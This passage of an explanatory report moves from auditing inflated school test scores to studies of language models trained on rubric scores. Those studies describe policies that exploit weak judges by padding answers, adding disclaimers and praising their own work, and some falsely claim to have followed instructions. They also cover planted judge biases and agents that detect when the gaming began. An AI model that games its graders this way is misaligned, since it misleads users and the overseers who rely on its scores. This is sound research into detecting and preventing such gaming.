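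Most of the questions came from published tests such as NAEP and the Massachusetts state test, and were often modified. The researchers ran two trials with these questions and used a change in the state's test for a third.

| Trial | Audit questions per pupil | Pupils | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate field test of new questions | 6 | Small random samples for each version | Few pupils, with little reason to try hard |
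| Questions placed in the live test | 4 | About a quarter of schools for each version | Very few audit questions |
| Standards newly added to the live test | More than 6 | Very large samples | Only one kind of audit question, chosen by the state's contractor |

None of the trials had results from before teachers began preparing for the tests, so the researchers couldn't measure the total inflation and compared groups of pupils instead. Their most important comparison was between pupils who had scored up to three points below the pass mark the year before and other pupils. Schools were judged by how many pupils passed, so teachers had the most to gain from drilling those just below the mark. Earlier studies had found that such pupils made extra progress on high-stakes tests but not on low-stakes ones. If the audit worked, the gap between scores on routine and audit questions should be larger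 for them than for other pupils.

In the fourth grade, seven of the eight versions of the test gave usable data, and in all seven the gap was significantly larger for pupils just below the pass mark. In six of them, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. In the trials using the live test, schools with more of these pupils also tended to have larger gaps, but the small field test showed no consistent pattern between schools. Poverty was associated with a smaller increase in the gap. In the trial with the most data, that increase was about a third as large as the one associated with being just below the pass mark.

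The differences for pupils near the pass mark were smallest on the two fourth-grade versions that used only material from outside the state's standards. Perhaps hardly any teachers covered these topics, in which case drilling would have made little difference to pupils' scores on them. Such questions are also the hardest to defend as an audit, because a school can reasonably object that nobody asked it to teach the material.

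The audit largely failed in the seventh grade. The style questions should have been harder than the routine questions they matched, but on most versions the difference was very small, which suggests that pupils' preparation worked equally well on both. In the eighth grade, the researchers replaced several audit questions that performed poorly in the field test. The later trial with newly tested standards was also uninformative for that grade, even though it had more audit questions. The state had apparently made the routine eighth-grade questions less predictable by then, so the two sets no longer differed enough. This kind of audit can therefore stop finding a gap because the graded test has improved.

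Koretz and colleagues conclude that the audit questions worked as expected in many of the trials, despite features of the design that made inflation hard to detect. The most serious was random error. To see why, suppose that a pupil's routine score consists of skill, inflation and error, while the audit score consists of skill and error. Subtracting one from the other removes skill but keeps both errors. With invented variances of 1 for inflation, 3 for error on the routine questions and 16 for error on the much shorter audit, the reliability of the gap is

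1 / (1 + 3 + 16) = 0.05

so only 5% of the variation between pupils' gaps reflects differences in inflation. The actual reliabilities were about this low. The researchers set aside versions below 0.05. Five of the eight fourth-grade versions reached 0.10, but only two of all the versions for the other grades did. Large numbers of pupils can average out some of this noise, but a real effect may still be too small to detect.

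Other choices had a similar effect. The researchers changed as little as possible in the style questions so that any extra difficulty would come from the unfamiliar feature. This made the comparison fairer, but some questions may have been so familiar that coaching still helped. In their own two trials, the researchers could use only multiple-choice audit questions, so they could not check whether pupils depended on that format. Pupils may also have tried less hard in the field test.

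These biases make the null results less worrying, but the positive ones could still have another explanation. The gap between an easier and a harder set of questions can vary with skill even without coaching. Very strong pupils answer nearly everything correctly and very weak ones struggle with both sets, so pupils in the middle may show the largest gap. Some pupils just below a pass mark are in that middle group. A more convincing test would compare them with pupils just above the mark, whose skill is similar but whose teachers had less reason to drill them. The pilots support the idea that audit questions can detect inflation, but finding no gap in another state would not be evidence that its scores were sound.

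### One test for incentives and another for measurement

Neal argues that a single test can't both measure pupils' progress and give teachers good incentives, and therefore proposes two tests. To compare results across years, an agency needs shared questions and consistent formats, but these make coaching possible.

The first would be a conventional low-stakes test, with linked scores that show how achievement changes over time. Officials would use the second to rate or reward teachers. It would never repeat a question, would vary its formats widely, and would not need to share a scale with earlier tests. Officials would group pupils who started the year at a similar level, rank them by their results at the end, and rate teachers by how well their pupils ranked within those groups.

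Neal compares this to a professor who knows that students collect old exams. The professor can reuse questions, which makes grading consistent but encourages students to memorise answers, or write new ones each year and grade on a curve, which gives students a better reason to learn the subject.

A large bank of questions would not be enough to prevent coaching. Neal expects that if the agency tried out every question in advance and kept only those that met strict guidelines, preparation companies would soon work out the guidelines. If it placed few restrictions on the questions and tried none in advance, coaching would be harder, but the agency would not know how difficult each year's test was. The incentive test therefore couldn't show whether pupils as a whole had improved, and its rankings of individual pupils would probably be less reliable. Neal thinks this is acceptable because a teacher's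 rating averages the results of many pupils, which cancels some of the error.

Koretz finds the proposal intriguing but points out several difficulties. Testing time would roughly double. The two tests would have to cover similar material, since few people would accept judging teachers on one curriculum and pupils on another, but separating the tests achieves less the more alike they are. Pupils might not try hard on a test that matters only to their teachers. The measurement test might not stay low-stakes, since teachers in the anonymous district of the 1991 study felt strong pressure over a test with no formal rewards or penalties.

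Koretz suggests a possible compromise within a single test. Many tests already contain some questions that every pupil answers and others that vary from pupil to pupil. The state could score pupils on the common questions and schools only on the varying ones. It would also make the varying questions much less predictable. This might lengthen the test, but pupils would have a reason to make an effort on every question.

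Making every question unpredictable would remove the need for an audit, but Koretz and Béguin consider that impractical because it would require too many new questions and linking them would be difficult. Koretz adds that unpredictable high-stakes tests can provoke intense protests from teachers and parents. A self-monitoring assessment needs fewer new questions but is also politically difficult, because everyone in the system, from teachers to state officials, benefits from large reported gains, and an audit can only leave those gains unchanged or reduce them. Koretz and Béguin therefore expect states to adopt such audits only if policy changes or an independent body with no stake in the scores takes charge of them.

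## Auditing language models trained on rubric scores

Developers can audit a model trained on rubric scores more easily than a state can audit its schools, because they can generate new responses at any point in training and grade each one in several ways. When the training score rises faster than quality, they need to determine whether the judge is misapplying the criteria or the criteria are incomplete.

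Judge failure means the judge credits responses for criteria they don't meet. When the criteria are incomplete, the judge can be right every time while the responses get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. The fever rubric is open to both problems. The judge may accept a vague phrase as a list of warning signs, and an answer with a dangerous dose can still meet the criterion on dosing.

An auditor can look for judge failure by regrading the responses with a better judge and the same rubric. This check can't reveal incomplete criteria, just as re-marking a school test can't reveal reallocation. To detect incomplete criteria, the auditor has to compare responses without the rubric and ask which is better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues ran both checks on the same models in a study published in May 2026.

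### The training runs and the reference panel

Their main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge is much cheaper to run, which is partly why developers still use judges like it.

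A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) supplied the reference scores and did not influence training. Before training began, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge with the panel's majority on the policy's responses.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Criteria wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Criteria wrongly credited, science |
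|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

A developer might think 83% agreement good enough. But these figures describe only the responses that the policy wrote before training.

### The exploitation rate

To follow judge failure during training, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the policy's answers to the same 300 test prompts every 25 steps. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

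exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

The table applies this to the fever rubric with invented judgments. In practice the weights are added up over all 300 prompts.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel members who accept it, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
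| Lists warning signs | 5 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| States that the dose depends on weight | 4 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 3 | Met | Met | 3 |
| Advises giving fluids often | 2 | Met | Met | 0 |
| Uses plain words | 1 | Not met | Met | 1 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. Of these, all three panel members reject only the criterion on warning signs, which has a weight of 5, so the rate is 5/10, or 50%. The whole panel also rejects the criterion on fluids, but it doesn't count because the judge had already credited it at step 100. The criterion on plain words counts as correct because one panel member accepts it. If a majority were enough to reject a criterion, the rate would be 60%, so requiring unanimity makes the measure cautious.

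The rates in the real runs depended heavily on the judge.

| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | Between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | Between 19% and 28%, with no upward trend |

In the weak medical run, the training score kept rising, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy therefore improved substantially before further gains in the training score became mostly false. By the end of the run, nearly two-thirds of the new credit went to criteria that no panel member thought the response had met.

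The exploitation rate is a share of new credit, so it can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. For example, if a judge wrongly gives 40 points of new credit at every checkpoint while correct new credit falls from 60 points to 20, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. An auditor should therefore read the rate together with the amount of new credit and the panel's score.

The policy's size made little difference to the pattern. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the larger policies earned higher scores from the panel. These runs make it less likely that the first result was a fluke. But each combination of policy, judge and subject had only one training run, so the size of any difference between runs is uncertain. All three policies are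 also small by 2026 standards.

As an outside check, a different model, GPT-4.1, graded both policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. These scores mean it lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper puts the loss at 25%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and scored 0.316 at step 450. The next section describes experiments in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) that also compare a training judge with a stronger one throughout training.

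### Three kinds of judging error

The four main runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. Mahmoud and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to explain each of the judge's errors in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types. The examples below are invented.

| Type of error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
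| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the dose and the time between doses, and the answer gives only the dose |
| The judge infers something that the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | The criterion asks for advice to see a doctor if the fever lasts three days, and the answer says to "keep an eye on it" |
| The judge matches too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a stiff neck as a warning sign, and the answer mentions aches |

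The most common error, at 32.9% of cases, was accepting one required element when the criterion demanded two. The judges made this error even though their instructions told them to credit a criterion only if the response met every part of it. Rubric writers could split compound criteria into separate ones, but this study didn't test whether that helps.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect general difficulties in checking rubrics, which a different judge would share. However, the same panel decided what counted as an error in every run, so the similar proportions could also arise if the panel is unusually strict about compound or implied statements.

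### How far to trust the panel

To test the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members and both training judges with human experts, who had decided whether responses met about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising passes and failures.

| Grader | Agreement with experts, medicine | Agreement with experts, science |
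|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |

The strong training judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so when it credits a criterion that the panel rejects, the panel may be wrong. Some of the 15% to 28% exploitation under the strong judge may therefore not be exploitation. The increase under the weak judge is harder to dismiss, because the panel's general strictness didn't change during the run. The experts had graded older models' responses to other prompts, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the panel was on the trained policy's unusual answers.

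Another comparison suggests that frontier models can be too strict. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) tested five candidate judges for a medical assistant designed for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, comparing them with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench judgments. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. GPT-5, an earlier model related to one panel member, marked nearly 19 percentage points fewer, while GPT-OSS-120B was only 3.8 points below the physicians. GPT-5 was better at spotting criteria that the physicians had rejected, but it also rejected 30% of those they had accepted. The panel's unanimity rule offers some protection, since one over-strict member alone can't make a credit count as incorrect.

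The same rule lets one lenient member hide a real error. The training judges and GPT-5.4 all come from OpenAI, so they might score the same features of a response highly. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that judges were more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the response came from their own family of models. Combining judges from several families reduced this bias but did not remove it. The responses in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs came from Qwen models, so the finding doesn't apply directly, but training could have shifted those responses toward a style that OpenAI's models overrate.

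A panel of AI judges can supplement human raters but can't replace them. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical advice, reviews evidence that ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from AI ratings of the same material, and that combining several AI judges improved agreement only a little. It recommends checking an AI judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because a judge that detects missing facts may still be poor at assessing safety.

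### Higher scores for worse answers

To look for incomplete criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 prompts from the medical policy trained with the strong judge and from the base model (the same model before training). The three panel models compared each pair of answers with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't. On 304 of the 432 prompts without ties, most judges chose the trained model with the rubric and the base model without it.

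The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column shows how the ratings changed when the same policy answered HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
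| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The real results resemble the invented research reports used earlier to explain the inflation formula, in which coverage improved while everything else got worse.

Judges without the rubric preferred the base model in all four runs, but the overall rating fell less when the training judge was stronger. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively. Judge failure therefore seems to account for much of the decline, and incomplete criteria are a likely cause of the rest.

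The evidence is weaker on HealthBench prompts, where a majority of the judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the trained model on 43% of prompts, excluding ties, compared with 18% in the main test. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's rubrics, which penalise faults more. That can't explain why these judges' ratings fell less, because the policy didn't train on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges didn't see them. Answer length is a likelier reason, because training made the policy's answers 2.8 times as long on the original prompts but only 1.7 times as long on HealthBench.

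### Criteria that reward inclusion

The training rubrics gave the policy little reason to avoid faults. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. Nearly half of the total weight was for stating particular facts. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might be false, padded or irrelevant.

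| Criteria | Weight | Met by base model | Met by trained model | Approximate effect on score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward inclusion | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | +13.4 |
| Penalise faults | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −0.2 |

The last column multiplies the weight by the change. The policy gained over 13 points by including more and lost a fifth of a point by committing more faults. It improved most on the criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, meeting 60.4% of them, up from 25.6%. Yet the judges without a rubric rated its answers slightly less safe than before, so the extra disclaimers apparently did little for safety.

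The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a policy's answers to the same prompt at different points in training. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the *share* of claims that were false had almost no correlation with meeting more of these criteria (−0.01). The extra errors seem to have come from making more claims rather than from each claim being less reliable.

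These are correlations, so they don't prove that inclusion criteria caused the longer answers. Other studies help with part of the argument.

- *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tests whether longer answers score higher by asking two models for concise, normal or detailed answers. Scores rose with length for both models, although the request for detail also changed what the answers contained.
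- *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) finds that longer answers to the same question usually scored higher. But one model's answers were 2.3 times as long as another's and scored no higher on average, which suggests that judges reward the criteria an answer covers and not its length as such.
- *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes a medical model whose answers became shorter when it trained on rubric scores, falling from an average of 683 tokens (words or word fragments) to 364. Rubric training therefore doesn't have to produce long answers.

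HealthBench scores can also reward length, so the steady HealthBench score under the strong judge isn't good evidence that the answers were better overall. According to *MDIA* (2026), a newer version, HealthBench Professional, corrects for this by deducting 0.0000294 from the score for each character beyond 2,000. At that rate, growing from 2,086 to 5,778 characters would lower an answer's score by about 0.11. The correction can change which model looks better. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol 67.9 to 62.4 before the correction and trails it 57.8 to 59.1 afterwards.

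Developers can add the missing penalties before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective rubrics before training, and the section on replacing criteria without losing comparability covers changes made during training.

### Whether judges without a rubric are biased

A judge that scores without the rubric can still be biased, because its instructions may favor short answers. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to give 7 for factual correctness to an answer with no errors, 5 to one with one or two errors, and 3 to one with three or four. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 10 claims has one error and earns a 5, while an answer with 30 claims has three errors and earns a 3. The instructions also said that a long list with several errors should score below a short, accurate answer.

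This is a defensible view of quality, since three false statements can do a patient more harm than one. But a doctor who wants every relevant detail and can recognise the errors might prefer the longer answer. The 78.4% figure therefore depends partly on how the instructions define a good answer. A stronger test would try several sets of instructions and ask physicians and patients to compare the same pairs.

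Known biases in model judges don't readily explain the preference for the base model. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of answers with the same content but different length or formatting. Four of the five strongly preferred headings, lists and other formatting to plain prose. Both Gemini models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the trained model wrote long answers, yet Gemini 3 Pro lowered that model's overall rating by 1.39 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by only 0.74. This is the opposite of what we would expect if these length preferences had decided the comparison. However, the newer models may have different preferences, and they were instructed to value conciseness.

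Models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rank one another's answers to physicians' questions. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The bias appeared both with and without a rubric. This bias should matter little when a judge compares two versions of the same Qwen model, but it would matter if a developer used the trained policy, or a closely related model, to audit the policy's answers.

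### The self-internalisation gap

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised the self-internalisation gap, a measure that needs no outside judge. It compares how the policy writes when given the rubric with how it writes without it.

1. The auditor puts the rubric in the policy's instructions and generates 10 responses to each of 300 prompts.
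2. For each response, the auditor calculates the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to it with the rubric in the instructions.
3. The auditor repeats the calculation for the same response without the rubric.
4. The auditor subtracts the result of step 2 from that of step 3 and averages the differences over all the responses.

The gap is normally negative, because responses written with the rubric are more probable when the policy is given the rubric. A gap near zero means that the policy writes much the same way without the rubric, as if it had learned the criteria. The size of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's output distributions with and without the rubric. The figures in the table are invented.

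| Checkpoint | Typical token probability with rubric | Typical token probability without rubric | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.40 | log(0.40/0.50) = −0.22 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.46 | log(0.46/0.50) = −0.08 |
| End | 0.50 | 0.43 | log(0.43/0.50) = −0.15 |

An auditor would keep the policy from the middle checkpoint, where the gap is closest to zero.

This can work because the policy can already satisfy most of the rubric when it sees the criteria. In medicine, the panel gave the base model 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without it. With the weak judge, the score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, so those responses were a stable standard. If the policy starts writing in ways that only fool the judge, it plausibly moves away from that standard and the gap widens again.

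In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two measures that both improve early in training will correlate to some extent, so comparing when they peak is a stricter test. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training score peaked at or near the end. For the three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical judge, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for choosing the checkpoint with the highest training score.

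Longer answers don't explain these results. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one, but the gap kept shrinking only under the strong judge.

The gap can't be used to detect incomplete criteria, because it is measured against a response written to satisfy the rubric. In the strong medical run, the gap kept improving until the end, but by then judges without the rubric preferred the base model on most prompts. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop a run with a weak judge, but would still need to compare answers without the rubric.

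### Planting a bias in the judge

Ordinary training runs don't reveal exactly when a policy starts to exploit its judge, because nobody knows all the judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias to the score. They call their system CHERRL. One judge applies the rubric and gives a clean score, while a second judge looks only for a planted feature:

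training score = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The difference between the two scores then shows how much the policy gains from the planted bias.

Wang and colleagues biased the judge towards one of four features at a time: particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise or a fixed structure. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical conversations from HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks. They dated the start of exploitation to the first training step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the favoured feature both passed set thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

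The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table measures whether good responses, those with a clean score above 0.5, were more likely than others to have the feature in the first 60 steps. It is the odds that a good response has the feature divided by the odds that any other response has it, so a value below 1 means that the feature was less common in good responses.

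| Task | Planted bias | Onset step | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Medical | Fixed structure | Not exploited | | |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed structure | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
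| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Warm closing phrases | Not exploited | | |

In each task, biases with lower odds ratios had later onsets. A feature that often accompanies good answers gets reinforced along with them, but one that accompanies poor answers is reinforced only if the score it adds outweighs their lower clean scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy didn't exploit the two remaining biases because the features were rare. GRPO can't reinforce a feature that no response in the group has. The relationship between odds ratio and onset is suggestive at best, because it is based on only six onsets from one small policy.

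Once the policy began to exploit a bias, the share of responses with the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed structure, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Exploitation also hurt task performance. Training on medical conversations without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bias toward warm closings, the score reached only 43.2, and with the bias toward self-praise it fell to 36.1.

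A model can learn to praise its own work even if no one deliberately trains it to. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a policy trained with a learned rubric reward that ended 133 of 541 answers with a summary or an assessment of its own work, compared with 10 for the base model. In 56 of those 133 answers, it claimed to have followed the instructions. The same policy failed 63% of the instructions about capital letters. A policy trained with a different rubric reward rarely ended its answers this way, so the habit depends on the particular scorer.

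*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tests a way to predict, before training, which of a judge's existing flaws a policy will exploit first. For each flawed pattern, Lyu and colleagues multiplied the share of the policy's responses that showed the pattern by the share of those responses that the judge accepted, and predicted that the pattern with the highest product would be exploited first. For example, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time has a product of 1.2%, so it should be exploited before a pattern that appears in 1% of responses and is accepted 90% of the time, which has a product of 0.9%. The prediction was correct in all 12 of the main runs in which exploitation occurred, whereas predictions from the acceptance rate alone were correct in only 6. The policy was small, the tasks were mathematics problems, and Lyu and colleagues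 had to make the patterns more common artificially before training. A developer could still use the same calculation to decide which of a judge's flaws to fix first.

### Finding the onset from training logs

Wang and colleagues used the known onsets in CHERRL to test automatic detectors. They built an agent (a language model that can use tools over many steps) and gave it a log of the prompts, rubrics, responses and training scores. They withheld the clean score and the identity of the planted bias. The agent typically compared early and late responses, guessed what shortcut the policy had learned, counted how often it appeared and then searched for the training step at which it began to spread.

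| Run | Reference onset | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, warm closing phrases | 68 | 75 |
| Medical, particular words | 91 | 86 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions, fixed structure | 301 | 383 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 |

The agent's errors total 120 steps, 82 of them from the run with a fixed structure. In that run the change was gradual, and different thresholds gave the most widely varying onsets. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also detected exploitation in all six runs, but its errors totaled between 198 and 420 steps, depending on the underlying model. A simpler monitor that examined 16 evenly spaced steps, one at a time, missed the exploitation in three runs. Giving it the training scores didn't help, which suggests that a detector needs to compare responses across steps.

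An auditing agent can identify when a problem started and still misdiagnose it. A second version of the agent, using a different model, dated the start of self-praise in the medical run to within one step but described the problem as a formatting template.

The agent had the whole log, including late responses in which the shortcut was obvious, so these results don't show that it could warn a developer during training. Wang and colleagues also scored the detectors only on the six runs with exploitation, which leaves the agent's false alarm rate unknown.

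## Varying which criteria are rewarded at each step

If the same criteria earn points throughout training, a policy that finds a shortcut keeps getting rewarded for it. Developers can try to prevent this by rotating criteria, which means changing which ones from an existing pool count toward the reward. Koretz and Béguin proposed rotating audit questions so that teachers couldn't prepare pupils for them. In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues rotate the rewarded criteria instead.

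At each training step, their method randomly omits a share f of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the usual weighted score from the rest. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so the method needs no extra judging. The name comes from neuron dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units of a neural network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

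### Why all responses need the same subset

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so it needs to grade them on the same criteria. Suppose answer A meets every criterion in the fever rubric except the one on dosing. Answer B also fails the dosing criterion and lists no warning signs.

| Criteria that count | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 11/15 = 0.73 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| The same three for both: warning signs, aspirin, plain words | 9/9 = 1.00 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
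| Different ones: dosing, aspirin, plain words for A; aspirin, fluids, plain words for B | 4/8 = 0.50 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

In the last row, B wins only because its criteria were easier. If each answer were scored on its own random set of three criteria, B would outscore A 11% of the time. B can't outscore A when both are scored on the same subset, because A meets every criterion that B meets. The two answers would tie on the 4 of 10 possible subsets that leave out the warning signs, and the policy would learn nothing from comparing them at that step.

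Subsets of real rubrics can disagree even more. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) split each rubric randomly in half and ranked the same responses by each half. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.12 to 0.27 across four datasets. Grading each response on its own random half would therefore often reward luck, and even grading all responses on the same half would give the policy a noisy signal.

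Sharing the subset also makes the divisor in the score irrelevant, because it cancels out when GRPO calculates the advantages. In the middle row of the table, A and B earn nine and four points, and their advantages are the same whether the formula divides those points by 9 or by 15.

### What dropout does to the advantage

Let δ be 1 or 0, depending on whether a response meets a criterion, minus the share of the group that meets it. With the full rubric, the response's lead over the group's average, in points, is

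u = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₖδₖ

If the method drops each criterion independently with probability f, the lead varies from one draw to the next, with

average = (1 − f)u

variance = f(1 − f)(w₁²δ₁² + w₂²δ₂² + … + wₖ²δₖ²)

On average, dropout shrinks every response's lead by the same factor, so it doesn't favour one response over another. But the variance depends on how the lead is spread across criteria. Suppose two responses each lead by 4 points and f is 0.5. If one criterion supplies the whole lead, the lead after dropout is either 4 or 0, with equal chance. If four criteria supply one point each, it is between 1 and 3 seven times out of eight. Both leads average 2 points after dropout, but the first has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1.

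Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout holds back a shortcut that satisfies a single criterion more than a broad improvement, because random noise slows learning. They present this as a motivating intuition rather than an established mechanism. One reason for caution is that the formula treats shortcuts and honest improvements alike. For example, an answer that scores higher than the others because only it gives the correct dose also depends on one criterion.

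The formula also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose the responses in a group differ on only one criterion. When that criterion counts, the advantages are the same as with the full rubric. When it is dropped, all the responses tie and their advantages are zero. The average advantage therefore falls to 1 − f of its former size, so dropout may slow single-criterion gains by shrinking the average advantage as well as by adding noise. If the responses differ on many criteria, the division restores most of the lost scale.

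It is less clear why dropout would stop a shortcut that works on every prompt. A 600-step run made about 1.3 passes through the data, which for the 29,418 science prompts means about 64 prompts per step. Each prompt has its own random subset of criteria. If "well-organized" appears in all their rubrics and f is 0.5, a tidy layout still earns points on about 32 prompts at every step. *RubricArmor* describes the aim of dropout as never optimising the same rubric twice, but no prompt repeats during the first pass even without dropout.

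### The two-judge experiment

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts from RubricHub, whose rubrics have nearly 30 criteria on average. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 training steps, each model answered prompts outside its training data, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much, so it served only as the reference judge.

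The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts. The science test used 368 prompts from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions. Yang and colleagues call both tests out-of-distribution, meaning they differ from the training data. The science test is less independent than the medical one because RubricHub's science prompts also came from ResearchQA, although the policy never trained on these 368 prompts.

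Besides the scores, they tracked overclaim, the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and the reference judge rejects. (The exploitation rate of Mahmoud and colleagues counts only newly credited criteria.)

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy at first improved according to both judges. In medicine, its reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak of 67.5%. By then the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

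The next table gives the average reference score from step 400 to step 600, in percent.

| Policy size | Subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
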